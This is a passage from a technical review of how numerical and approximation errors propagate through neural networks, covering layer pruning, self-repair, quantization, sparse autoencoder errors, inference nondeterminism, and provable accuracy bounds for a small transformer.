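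They also suggest that the plateaus may arise because the model has learned general robustness, or because it returns unusual activations to the range of natural ones without treating features separately. Under either explanation, the difference between concept directions and controls would still need explaining, but it would not show that the model rounds each feature to a valid value.

### What remains of the noise

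Few experiments measure whether the error itself disappears. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) adds a vector to the residual stream and tracks it through later layers. The stream gradually returns towards its original direction, and the part of the error along the added vector decays exponentially. The paper concludes that the network actively weakens the disturbance.

Both results could occur without the network removing the error. The stream's direction can recover because the stream grows faster than the error, as Basu and colleagues observed in GPT-2 Small. The error's component along the added vector can shrink because later layers rotate the error into other directions. Tracking the error's full length would distinguish these cases from removal.

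In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026), Olmo3.1-32B could locate noise in its own activations with high accuracy, although it rarely reported noise when asked whether there was any. Later layers therefore had not removed the noise completely. This is compatible with a plateau in a model's ordinary predictions, because the remaining trace may affect only answers about the noise.

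### Deleting whole layers

Deleting a layer removes its entire update from the residual stream, which is a much larger and less random error. Basu and colleagues tested this in LLaMA-2-7B, which has 32 layers, and found the first two indispensable. Deleting any one of 21 others raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by less than 0.5 from a baseline of 5.47.

Removing more layers quickly increased the damage. The table compares three ways of choosing which layers to remove: those that changed the relative error least, those whose output was most similar to their input, and a blend of the two. Accuracy is the average on four multiple-choice tests, where guessing would score about 38%.

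| Layers deleted | How they were chosen | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5.5 | 72.3% |
| 4 | Least change in relative error | 8.6 | 65.1% |
| 4 | Most similar output and input | 8.8 | 68.2% |
| 8 | Least change in relative error | 16.2 | 58.3% |
| 8 | Most similar output and input | 25.3 | 59.9% |
| 8 | Blend of both | 14.2 | 60.0% |

Choosing more carefully which layers to remove can reduce the loss in performance. *SimDiff* (2026) kept over 91% of the same model's performance after removing a quarter of its layers. But deleting four random layers from Mistral-7B gave perplexities from 8.7 to 134.7 in three attempts, compared with 6.3 for the intact model. That the choice of layers matters this much suggests that later layers do not reliably compensate for missing ones.

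A simpler explanation for the successes is that each middle layer contributes only a small part of the residual stream. Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, provide further evidence against complete self-correction. They evaluated about 53,000 pruned models from four families, with and without a linear map in place of the missing layers. The best layers to remove were spread out without the map but formed one continuous block with it, because the map could compensate for the interaction between neighboring layers. If the remaining layers already did this, adding the map would have much less effect on which layers to remove.

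Multiple-choice tests can also hide the damage from deleting layers. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) finds that deleting even one layer can sharply reduce scores on math word problems and programming tasks, while summarization remains largely stable. *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies* (2026) finds that pruned models often fail at generating text despite performing well on other tasks. How well a network tolerates a deleted layer therefore depends on how much precision the task requires.

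### Self-repair

The most suggestive evidence for active correction comes from deleting smaller parts. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they removed one layer's output, later layers changed their outputs in ways that partly compensated for the loss. They considered this surprising because a model never loses a layer in normal use, so it isn't obvious why it would learn to compensate.

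Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied this on ordinary text by replacing the output of one attention head, a small part of an attention layer, with the head's output on an unrelated text. A head's direct effect is the amount its output adds to the score of the correct next token without passing through later layers. If that effect is 0.5 but replacing the head's output lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up for the other 0.3.

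In measurements over a million tokens, many heads in Pythia-1B showed this self-repair. It was almost never complete and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes the rest of the model added back more than had been lost.

Part of the effect comes from normalization. A useful head often writes in the same direction as the rest of the residual stream, so removing its output makes the stream shorter. The final normalization then divides by a smaller number, which amplifies what remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this could account for about 30% of self-repair. They trace another part to a few neurons that normally erase some of the head's output and have less to erase once the head is gone. They conclude that self-repair is unlikely to have a single, clear explanation.

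In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that it does have one. They asked models from the Gemma, Qwen, Llama and Mistral families whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the signal that separated the two answers. They then reduced that signal gradually instead of deleting it, and measured how much later neurons and other components contributed to the answer.

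A component that switches on when something fails should stay at its normal value until the signal falls below some level. Instead, the contributions changed in a nearly straight line:

contribution = baseline + γλ.

λ is 1 for the normal signal, 0 when the signal no longer separates true from false, and −1 when it is reversed. If γ is negative, the component opposes the signal even in the intact model. Deleting the signal also removes this opposition, so the component appears to repair the damage.

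Of the 81 components they tested, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. The straight lines also predicted measurements at intermediate values of λ that had been left out of the fit. Normalization explained at most 4.5% of the changes they checked for its effect. This figure is not directly comparable to the 30% that Rushing and Nanda estimated, because Rushing and Nanda studied different parts of the model on ordinary text.

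Suppose a neuron adds 10 to the score of the right answer, and a later neuron opposes it by subtracting a fifth of that, or 2. Deleting the first neuron then lowers the score by 8 instead of 10, which looks like 20% self-repair. An error of 1 in the first neuron's output also shrinks to 0.8. But the useful signal shrinks by the same fraction, so the later neuron only applies a gain below 1 in one direction and doesn't restore the correct value.

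This explanation also doesn't require a model to be prepared for damage it never encounters. Ahmad and colleagues tested it mainly on true-or-false questions, using components selected because their weights were linked to words for truth or falsehood. In GPT-2 Small, on a different task, seven of the ten attention heads they could test followed the same rule, and all seven opposed the signal. The response is linear only within the signal's natural range and levels off beyond a full reversal.

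## When errors do compound

Errors cancel only if they are unrelated to one another and to the directions that the network amplifies. Real approximations can break both conditions. Even an error that stays small inside the network can change which word a language model writes next.

### Error growth in quantized models

Errors that share a direction grow in proportion to the number of layers, while unrelated errors grow in proportion to its square root. In *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?*, Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters by rounding the weights of the trained 64-layer model Qwen3-32B and a randomly initialized copy to four bits. Rounding changed both sets of weights by nearly the same relative amount, but the final error vector was 5.5 times as long in the untrained model.

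In the untrained model, the length of the error grew like ℓ^0.80, where ℓ is the number of layers. Over 64 layers, that is growth by a factor of 28, compared with 8 if each layer contributed an independent error of equal size. Errors therefore do compound in this model, though far more slowly than the worst-case bound allows.

In the trained model, the error in each layer's update tended to oppose the error carried over from earlier layers. This cancelled 63% of the growth in squared relative error that the updates would otherwise have caused. Growth of the residual stream cancelled another 18%.

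The layers' response to the error in their input accounted for 99.9% of the opposition. In the recurrence from the first section, the opposition therefore comes almost entirely from the matrix J, which transforms inherited errors, rather than from the fresh rounding error δ. The layers subtract part of the error they receive, much as the opposing neurons that Ahmad and colleagues found subtract part of a signal. This may help explain why Zhou and colleagues measured gains near 1 in larger models.

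To test how much the opposition matters, Chen and colleagues changed the direction of the update errors in layers 17 to 48 but kept their length. Turning these errors perpendicular to the inherited error made the final relative error 2.9 times as large. Reversing the ones that opposed the inherited error, so that they reinforced it, made the final relative error 8.4 times as large.

Most of these figures exclude about 0.28% of positions in the text, where the error greatly changed the length of the stream and the opposition could no longer limit it. Some of these rare failures ruined the output, and an average over typical positions gives little information about them.

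Reusing layers also makes errors harder to cancel. Looped transformers run the same layers several times, so each pass repeats the same weight errors. *LoopQuant* (2026) measured two such models while they solved math problems with weights and activations rounded to four bits. With conventional quantization, the relative error accumulated over the passes and spiked periodically. In one case it stayed above 1.2 for several layers after the first pass, meaning the error was larger than the correct activations. By contrast, *Effective Interplay between Sparsity and Quantization* (2024) quantized single layers of OPT-2.7B, an ordinary transformer, and found that the relative error stayed about the same through all later layers.

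### Compensating for inherited errors

Many quantization methods process one layer at a time. They choose rounded weights that reproduce the layer's output as closely as possible on a small sample of text. Several recent methods also try to undo errors from earlier layers by giving the layer the inaccurate activations and choosing weights that bring its output closer to the original model's.

Guo (2026), in *When Does Compensating Inherited Quantization Error Help?*, shows that this can backfire. Let a be the part of the inherited error that the layer can remove, and b the error from rounding the layer's own weights. Compensating with strength α, where 0 means none and 1 means full compensation, changes the squared error by

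−α(2 − α)‖a‖² − 2α(a·b).

If b averages to zero whatever the inherited error is, the second term vanishes on average and compensation helps. But if a and b point in opposite directions, they already partly cancel. With a = 1 and b = −0.9, the total error is 0.1, and removing a leaves an error of −0.9.

The formula suggests that half-strength compensation keeps three quarters of the benefit in the first term and halves any harm from the second. In Guo's tests on two 8-billion-parameter models at four bits, half strength beat no compensation every time. The formula is only a rough guide because it holds b fixed, whereas compensation changes the weights and therefore their rounding errors. According to *Rethinking Residual Errors in Compensation-based LLM Quantization* (2026), earlier methods also did not account for an error that the change in weights itself introduces.

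Limiting the range of weights creates a bias, and correcting other errors can then increase the total error. In one of Guo's examples, the only allowed weights are 0, 1, 2 and 3, so a weight of 4 always becomes 3. Correcting a neighboring weight raises the mean squared error from 0.625 to 1.375, because the neighbor's error had been offsetting part of the bias.

For a network of linear layers, Guo proves that compensation never increases the average squared output error if the rounding errors are random, average to zero and have the same variance with and without compensation. The result can fail for ReLU networks and for fixed rounding errors. A counterexample with fixed errors and two linear layers of one neuron each refutes a guarantee published for one of these methods.

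Whether errors compound also depends on the target each layer is trained to match. *Benchmarking Post-Training Quantization in LLMs* (2025) attributes the collapse of one method, OmniQuant, on LLaMA3 models to each layer learning from the outputs of earlier quantized layers, which corrupts its target as well as its input. *Activation Sensitivity as a Unifying Principle for Post-Training Quantization* (2026) lists OmniQuant among the methods that compensate for earlier errors by running each layer on activations from the quantized layers before it. Both explanations are plausible, but they can't both describe the main effect on LLaMA3.

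Noda (2026), in *Cross-Layer Error Compensation and Finite-Sample Feature-Statistics Matching*, optimizes all layers together and tracks the total error with the same kind of recurrence as in the first section. The advantage of compensation grew on types of text outside the sample. But Guo found that choosing compensation strengths that lowered the whole network's loss on the sample didn't reliably lower its loss on new text.

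### Errors in the most sensitive direction

The gain is an average over random directions, so it is a poor guide to how much a deliberately chosen error will grow. An adversarial example is an input with a small change chosen to alter the network's output.

Adversarial perturbations, which are small input changes chosen to alter the output, exist even in a network with one layer. Suppose the output is f(x) = w·x, with d inputs and random weights w. Since w is unrelated to x, the output is typically only about ‖w‖‖x‖/√d. Moving x directly against w changes the output as fast as possible, so a step of about ‖x‖/√d is enough to reverse its sign. With 10,000 inputs, that is 1% of the input's length. A random change would have to be about 100 times longer, because only about 1/√d of its length lies along w.

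This matrix has only one row, so it has only one nonzero singular value. Its operator norm is √d times its typical stretch, the largest ratio possible. The error can do damage without growing from layer to layer.

*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) proves that the same thing happens in random ReLU networks with a fixed number of sufficiently wide layers. For any given input x, with high probability over the random weights, a short step along the gradient, the direction in which the output changes fastest, reverses the output's sign and leaves it at least as large in magnitude as before. The step's length is at most ‖x‖/√d times a constant and a factor that depends on how high the probability needs to be.

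The proof relies on the network being nearly linear around the input. A step this short switches few neurons on or off, and Bartlett and colleagues show that the gradient barely changes along it, so the network responds much like the single random layer above.

The constant grows exponentially with depth, and the required widths also grow quickly, so the theorem doesn't give a useful attack size for most specific networks. It also can't hold at every depth. As the correlation map suggests, a sufficiently deep random ReLU network gives almost the same output for every input, which makes it resistant to attack.

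The overall scale of the weights doesn't affect the theorem, so it also covers networks with He initialization, whose gain is 1. Such a network can therefore pass on random noise without amplifying it and still give a different answer after a tiny, well-chosen change to its input. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether adversarial examples in trained networks have the same cause.

### The errors of sparse autoencoders

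The errors in an interpretation of a network fall somewhere between random noise and a deliberate attack. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that researchers train to approximate a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, in the hope that each direction stands for a recognizable feature. The approximation is never exact, and the difference between it and the original activations is the autoencoder's error.

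In 2024, Wes Gurnee found that inserting these rewritten activations into GPT-2 Small changed its predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as adding random errors of the same length did. He measured the change with *KL divergence*, which compares two sets of predicted probabilities. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, confirmed the gap but traced much of it to the choice of random errors. Gurnee's random errors were equally likely to point in any direction, whereas real activations vary much more in some directions than in others.

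Lee and Heimersheim instead took the difference between two random vectors with the same covariance as real activations. In layer 6, errors in these directions did nearly as much damage as the autoencoder's errors, though the match varied between layers, so the autoencoder's errors no longer look unusually harmful. But they still do more damage than noise of the same length spread evenly over all directions, so a test with such noise would underestimate their effect.

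*Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* shows that these errors are far from random. A linear function of the original activations predicts about half of the error vector and over 90% of the variation in its length. Larger and smaller autoencoders mostly have high error on the same passages of text. If autoencoders at different layers do too, their errors may reinforce each other.

Correction may also work less well around artificial activations. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) built synthetic activations from autoencoder features that matched real ones in several statistical and geometric properties. The plateaus around the synthetic activations were still less pronounced than those around real activations.

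An autoencoder can score well and still damage the model considerably. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) inserted an autoencoder with 16 million features into GPT-4, and the loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Yet the autoencoder scored 98.2% on a standard measure that compares this damage with the damage from setting the activations to zero. Setting them to zero is so destructive that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison.

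### Replacing many layers at once

A *transcoder* imitates a feed-forward layer, computing its output from a small number of active features. *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (2025) reports that replacing just one layer of Pythia-160M with a transcoder raised the loss to that of a version trained on a quarter of the data. The paper didn't test replacing every feed-forward layer, but says that doing so would probably make the model unusable.

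In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced all the MLP layers in an 18-layer language model with a *cross-layer transcoder*, in which each feature can contribute to the outputs of several later layers. The largest version predicted the same next token as the original model on 50% of test prompts. These prompts were fairly hard, since they included only cases where the original model was right but less than 80% confident.

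Reconstruction errors can compound across layers. One likely cause is that a transcoder learns from the original model's activations but receives increasingly inaccurate ones once transcoders replace the earlier layers. Its own error can then grow with the error it inherits, which adds to the gain. A 50% match with the original model's predicted tokens doesn't prove that errors compounded this way, because many independent errors could also change the predicted token.

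To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add each layer's error back, so the replacement's output matches the original's exactly. They also hold the attention patterns fixed. This stops the drift, but it doesn't guarantee that the replacement works the same way as the original or responds the same way to changes.

An experiment on image models shows that drift also depends on which tokens contain errors. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) replaced the feed-forward layers of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Replacing all 12 layers' outputs for only the token that represents the whole image left accuracy almost unchanged. Replacing outputs for every token clearly lowered accuracy, but not when the replacement was limited to the last two layers. A possible explanation is that attention keeps supplying accurate information as long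 as the other tokens are exact.

The size of the errors doesn't determine their effect either. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons in the feed-forward layers of Gemma 3 4B and passed their output through a learned linear map. This method produced much larger reconstruction errors than transcoders did, but the modified model's predictions were closer to the original's. They trained the map partly on those predictions, which may have steered the errors into directions that matter less.

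Lee and Heimersheim found a similar pattern in autoencoders trained to preserve GPT-2's predictions. The autoencoders' errors were large but had little effect. When the researchers lengthened these errors beyond about 50, the effect rose sharply, though two real activations are typically about 82 apart. Training can therefore produce errors that have little effect on the rest of the network, as well as errors that align with its sensitive directions, but the first kind may still have a large effect if they grow.

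Agreement also depends heavily on the test prompts. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), the token output by a replacement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model matched the original's 98.7% of the time on the paper's own prompts. If the original model gives one token a much higher probability than any other, that token may remain the most likely even after a large error.

### When a small error changes a token

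A language model generates one token at a time, and each token becomes part of its next input. In greedy decoding, the model always picks the most probable token, so a small error either has no effect on the text or changes which token it picks.

Rounding can cause such a change because it makes a computed sum depend slightly on the order in which the numbers are added. For example, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 gives 0, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) gives 0.1. A server usually processes several users' requests in a batch, and the size of the batch can affect the order of addition. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) identifies this as the main reason identical requests get different answers under greedy decoding.

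Thinking Machines asked a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers had the same first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When Thinking Machines made the order of addition the same for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), this remedy slows matrix multiplication by about 20% and doesn't remove differences between types of GPU.

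These changes don't require errors to grow much inside the network, and Yao and colleagues saw little such growth when they compared GPUs. *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (Islam, Villarreal and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this. It reports that rounding erased most of the tiny changes made to the input of Llama-3.1-8B, but a few changed the output by millions of times their own size.

The ratio is so large mainly because the initial change is so small. Even a tiny change can cause rounding differences of ordinary size once it affects any rounding step. The reported drift in the final activations was only about 0.0001 on one set of prompts and 0.015 on another. The large ratio therefore doesn't imply the steady exponential growth seen in the chaotic phase of random networks.

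Small differences matter when two tokens are nearly tied. Islam and colleagues adjusted the input of a prompt about the capital of France until two tokens had almost equal scores. They then tested a grid of inputs spaced 10^−10 apart, and about 16% of neighboring points gave different top-scoring tokens.

### Growth over generated text

Near-ties between candidate tokens become hard to avoid in long texts. If rounding changes the chosen token with a probability of 0.1% at each step, 37% of texts still match the ones generated without rounding error after 1,000 tokens, but only 0.005% do after 10,000. After the first change, the model's input differs, so the difference in its activations no longer comes from rounding alone. A bound on the error in one pass through the layers doesn't limit how far the texts diverge unless it also rules out a changed token.

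*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li et al., 2025) measured this divergence across 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. The table shows the standard deviations on 30 competition math problems with greedy decoding. The 16-bit format was bfloat16, which is eight times coarser than half precision.

| Model | Accuracy, 16-bit | Accuracy, 32-bit | Answer length in tokens, 16-bit |
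|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 points | 0 | 9,190 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 points | 0 | 9,349 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 points | 0 | 211 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 points | 0 | 119 |

The first two are reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps. Their answers were longer partly because the test allowed them up to 32,768 tokens and the other two only 2,048. On a larger set of math problems, over 90% of the first model's answers diverged in 16-bit arithmetic, compared with 2.2% in 32-bit. Storing the weights in 16 bits but computing in 32 kept the share that diverged below 3.4%.

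Rounding can change a model's answers without making them worse. When Yuan and colleagues sampled 64 random answers per competition problem and averaged the results, each model's 16-bit accuracy varied by less than one point between setups. Rounding changed individual answers much more than average accuracy.

Quantization shows the same contrast. When Chen and colleagues rounded Qwen3-32B to four bits, the most probable token changed at 8% to 13% of positions. At that rate, a generated text would typically diverge from the original model's within about a dozen tokens. Yet average accuracy on six multiple-choice tests fell by only 0.43 points. These tests don't require long answers, and Chen and colleagues leave open how the errors behave over longer texts.

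A method called Soft Thinking lets researchers separate the two kinds of growth more directly. It feeds a weighted average of likely tokens back into the model instead of choosing one, so a near-tie no longer causes a sudden switch, but differences can still grow through the feedback. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) reports that rounding differences usually stayed tiny when the outputs settled into a repeating cycle but grew when the outputs were chaotic.

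The paper also ran Soft Thinking on 256 math problems with a 7-billion-parameter model. Changing the batch size from 16 to 8 changed 21% of the answers. When both runs received the same recorded feedback at every step, only 6% changed. Most of the changes therefore depended on differences carried from one step to the next, not only on those that arose in a single pass through the layers.

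## Proving a bound for one trained network

A proof about a network has to cover every input, not just the ones an experiment tests, so it can't assume that errors cancel just because they usually do. Gross and colleagues wrote such proofs for a transformer small enough that they could also compute its true accuracy and measure how far each proven bound fell short of it.

### A transformer that finds the largest number

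The network reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and outputs the largest. It has one attention layer with a single head and no feed-forward layers, and it represents each number as a list of 32 activations. It has 64^4 possible inputs, about 16.8 million, which is few enough to run them all. Gross and colleagues trained 151 of these networks from different random starting points, each on less than 2.5% of the possible inputs. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of all inputs.

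They then worked out how the networks do it. At the last position, the attention head gives each of the four numbers a score. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the head copies the numbers into the output in proportion to their weights. Raising a number by 1 raises its score by about 1.24, which multiplies its weight by about 3.4. The largest number therefore gets most of the weight.

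The copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but a number that small is the largest of the four in only about 0.01% of inputs. The order of the numbers barely matters, and neither does the direct path, through which the last number affects the output without going through attention.

### What a shorter proof costs

Each proof consists of a general theorem and a record of a computation on one network's weights. The theorem is that this computation, run on any network of this design, never returns more than the network's true accuracy. The computation is a certificate, since it proves a bound from the weights alone. The record is by far the longer part, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the record.

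The simplest way to certify a bound is to run the network on every input. This gives the exact accuracy without requiring any understanding of the network, but it quickly becomes impossible as inputs get longer. For a network that finds the largest of 20 numbers, it would take about 2^148 operations, roughly 2^70 times as many as training GPT-3 took.

A shorter proof sorts the inputs into groups and assumes the worst case within each group. Because attention computes a weighted average, a network that is right on certain simple sequences, which contain at most three different numbers, must also be right on the more varied sequences that mix those numbers. The number of cases then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size (64 here), however long the input is. This proof guarantees an accuracy of at least 95.3%. When the task is to find the largest of 20 numbers, it guarantees at least 88.4%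 and runs in under two minutes.

A proof that takes less than cubic time requires more knowledge of how the network works. Because attention favors larger numbers whatever the last number is, a proof can group all numbers far enough below the largest and treat each as if it did as much harm as the worst of them. The proof doesn't cover inputs where the second-largest number is too close to the largest. In the network that Gross and colleagues examined most closely, these were about 6.9% of inputs.

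Bounding the parts of the network separately loses more accuracy, because their worst cases may not be able to occur together. Suppose one part contributes y and another contributes −y, where y lies between 0 and 10. The total is always 0, but adding the minimums gives −10. Moving what the two parts share from one to the other before taking the minimums fixes this. Without this step, the guarantee of the basic sub-cubic proof falls from 70.2% to 34.9%.

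Gross and colleagues combined such choices into 102 proof strategies and ran them on all 151 networks. The table gives the average guarantee for six of them.

| Proof | Operations (approximate) | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic, attention scores computed in full | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, some of the matrices behind the scores multiplied | 4 million | 67.5% |
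| Sub-cubic, none of those matrices multiplied | 2 million | 31.6% |
| The same, with a cheaper bound on the direct path too | 2 million | 28.3% |

The networks are equally accurate in every row, so the whole decline comes from the proofs. The last three proofs don't save operations at this size, but parts of their computation grow more slowly as networks get larger. The check of the copying step still requires multiplying matrices in full, because Gross and colleagues found no way to bound it with less computation.

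The guarantee also depends on how well the explanation fits the network. Among proofs that reduce the attention scores to a single pattern, networks whose scores followed that pattern more closely tended to get higher guarantees. The choice of bounding method can matter even more. A bound on the direct path that uses only singular values reduces the guarantee to 0.0003%, or about 57 of the 16.8 million inputs, while another method that takes a similar amount of computation gives 63.3%.

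All these proofs treat the weights as exact real numbers. Gross and colleagues leave the network's own rounding errors to future work.

### The error in the attention scores

The drop from 67.5% to 31.6% comes from a single error term. The scores form a 64 × 64 table, with a row for each possible last number and a column for each number it can attend to. Leaving aside the small effect of order, this table is a product of four matrices:

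S = E₁ Q Kᵀ E₂ᵀ.

E₁ and E₂ hold the activations that represent the 64 numbers, and Q and K are 32 × 32 matrices of attention weights. The superscript T swaps a matrix's rows and columns. The largest singular value of S averages 7,800 and the second largest only 13, so nearly all of S follows one pattern, in which larger numbers score higher whatever the last number is.

The proof must also bound what this pattern leaves out. Multiplying the four matrices would give it exactly, but a shorter proof is supposed to avoid that work. Gross and colleagues instead remove the one or two largest components from each matrix and compute their contribution exactly. The product of the four remainders is the error term. The remainders look like noise, with roughly normally distributed entries and no dominant singular value.

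Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so the error matters only through the differences between entries in the same row of the error term. In the most closely studied network, the largest such difference is 1.85, while moving one column to the right in S raises the entry by about 7. (The network later divides all entries by √32, which turns the 7 into the 1.24 mentioned earlier.) The error therefore changes the comparison between two numbers by at most about as much as a quarter of a step in their size would.

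This is how large the error could be according to each bound:

| Method | Largest possible row difference | Equivalent steps in number size |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply all four remainders (exact) | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Multiply some of them and bound the rest | 5.7 | 0.8 |
| Operator norm of the whole product | 10.7 | 1.5 |
| Product of the four operator norms | 43 | 6 |
| Recursive row-difference bound | 97 | 14 |
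| Product of the four Frobenius norms | 2,732 | 390 |

The bounds in the rows with norms use the fact that subtracting one entry of a matrix row from another is the same as multiplying that row by a vector with one 1, one −1 and zeros elsewhere. This vector has length √2, so the difference is at most √2 times the matrix's operator norm. The operator norms of the four remainders are about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4, and their product is about 30, which gives the bound of 43. The Frobenius norm takes less computation and is never smaller than the operator norm, so it also gives a valid bound. But the four Frobenius norms multiply to 1,932, which gives a bound of 2,732. The numbers themselves span only 63 steps, so this bound would allow the error to be much larger than the signal.

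The recursive bound is the best of those that take time proportional to the number of weights. For a product AB, the difference between entries i and j of row r is the sum over k of

A_rk (B_ki − B_kj).

The bound replaces each A_rk with its absolute value and each bracket with the largest difference in row k of B. It then treats B as a product in the same way, and so on. This discards the signs in three sums of 32 terms each, so positive and negative terms can no longer cancel. The resulting bound is 52 times the true value, or a factor of about 3.7 per sum.

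This weakens the guarantee so much because, if the error could be as large as 14 steps, the proof can rely on attention only when the largest number exceeds every smaller one by at least 14. By a rough count, 40% of inputs meet that condition, and other losses plausibly account for the rest of the drop to 31.6%. By contrast, the bound of 5.7 is equivalent to less than one step, and using it lowers the guarantee by less than three percentage points compared with computing the scores in full.

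In this study, the bounds compound across four matrices within one attention layer, with no activation function between them. The experiments don't test Gross and colleagues' speculation about networks with many layers.

### How well independence predicts the error

Gross and colleagues compare the true error only with bounds, but their figures also allow a comparison with an estimate. Across all the networks, the product of the four Frobenius norms averages 1,888. The matrices meet at three inner dimensions of 32, so by the product rule for unrelated matrices, the Frobenius norm of the error term should be about

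1,888 / 32^1.5 ≈ 10.4.

The measured norm averages 13.1, with a standard deviation of 1.9 between networks. Assuming independence therefore gives an estimate about 20% too low, while the bound is 144 times too high. The estimate needs only the four norms and the sizes of the matrices. The explanation for why the error stays small, that unrelated matrices are misaligned, is short and easy to understand. It isn't a proof, because the calculation doesn't rule out a network whose matrices line up.

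The four remainders do line up slightly. Gross and colleagues replaced the entries with random ones, either by shuffling them or by drawing new ones from a normal distribution. Over 100 trials, the largest row difference averaged 1.31, with a standard deviation of 0.13. The real value of 1.85 is about four standard deviations above that average.

They suspect that the structure comes from the training data. When the largest number is high, the runner-up tends to be further below it, so the network can still be correct with larger errors in the scores of high numbers. The errors are larger in that corner of the table. The same network's norms also fit this explanation. The error term has a Frobenius norm of about 12, which is only about 12% above the 10.7 expected under independence. Its largest row difference is 41% larger than in the random trials, which suggests that much of the excess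 is in a few entries.

The test covers one network, and it would probably miss structure that doesn't affect the largest row difference. The structure it found does little harm, since even an error of 1.85 amounts to only a quarter of a step. Assuming random noise would therefore have predicted the network's accuracy almost correctly, even though the noise isn't random.

### A cheap check with random vectors

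Another way to bound the error, which Gross and colleagues don't consider, requires neither assuming independence nor multiplying the matrices together. Multiplying a vector of 64 independent standard normal numbers by the four remainders one after another gives a vector whose squared length equals, on average, the squared Frobenius norm of the whole product. This takes 6,144 multiplications per vector, compared with 262,144 for multiplying out the matrices.

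One vector gives an unreliable estimate, but the average over several is much better. With k vectors, the chance that the true norm is more than twice the estimate is at most

(e^0.75 / 4)^(k/2).

This is about three in a million for 40 vectors, whatever the matrices are. For an error term with norm 12, the resulting bound on the row difference would typically be about 2 × 12 × √2 ≈ 34, roughly a third of the recursive bound.

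The same vectors can also give a tighter bound. Each entry of the result depends on only one row of the error term, so averaging its square over the 40 vectors estimates that row's squared length. The chance that any of the 64 rows is more than twice its estimated length is below one in 5,000. If all the rows were equally long, each would have length 1.5, and the bound on the row difference would be about 4.2. Uneven rows would raise the bound, but a value near 4.2 would amount to less than one step and should make the proof only slightly less accurate.

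For this tiny network, using 40 vectors takes nearly as much work as multiplying out the matrices. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 and 1,000 activations per token, 60 vectors would cover all 50,000 rows about as reliably and need about 400 times fewer multiplications than the full product.

The small risk that the bound fails comes from the random choice of test vectors. The bound therefore holds with the same probability for any network, even one whose matrices training has aligned, provided that the checker draws the vectors after the weights are fixed. It isn't a proof in the sense Gross and colleagues use, because they require a bound that is never wrong. It also doesn't explain why the error is small.

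The method also requires the error term to be a product of matrices, because multiplying such a product by a few random vectors is enough to estimate its overall size. With activation functions between the matrices, the network can behave differently on inputs that weren't tested, so the guarantee no longer applies.

### Why the absence of structure is hard to certify

Proving that the four remainders have nothing in common would tighten the deterministic bounds, but this may be difficult because a matrix can lack any harmful structure even when no fast algorithm can certify that it does. *Computational Hardness of Certifying Bounds on Constrained PCA Problems* (Bandeira, Kunisky and Wein, 2019) gives strong evidence of this for a simple problem about random matrices.

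Suppose W is a large symmetric n × n matrix whose entries are random normal numbers with variance 1/n (2/n on the diagonal). Each row i gets a sign sᵢ, either +1 or −1, and the signs are chosen to maximize the sum of W_ij sᵢ sⱼ over all i and j, divided by n. For nearly every such matrix, the maximum is about 1.526. The largest eigenvalue of W is an upper bound that is quick to compute, but it is loose, at about 2.

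Bandeira and colleagues conclude that no polynomial-time algorithm can reliably certify a bound below 2. Finding good signs is much easier. If a widely believed conjecture from physics is true, a fast algorithm can find signs that get as close to 1.526 as desired, but it can't prove that no other signs do better.

Their argument uses a random matrix with hidden structure. They rotate the matrix so that one secret choice of signs scores nearly 2, without changing the eigenvalues. A certificate must never be wrong, so it has to return nearly 2 or more for this rotated matrix. If it returned less for ordinary random matrices, it could be used to distinguish the two kinds, which they argue no fast algorithm can do. Their evidence is that no simple polynomial in the data separates the two kinds. Researchers believe this test correctly identifies hard problems in many settings, but it isn't a proof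 of hardness.

The gap between 1.526 and 2 is modest, but other problems have larger ones. One such problem involves a long list of random conditions, each requiring at least one of three yes-or-no variables to have a given value. When there are many more conditions than variables, the best assignment satisfies only about seven eighths of the conditions. Yet known results suggest that even certifying that no assignment satisfies them all is hard unless the list is far longer still.

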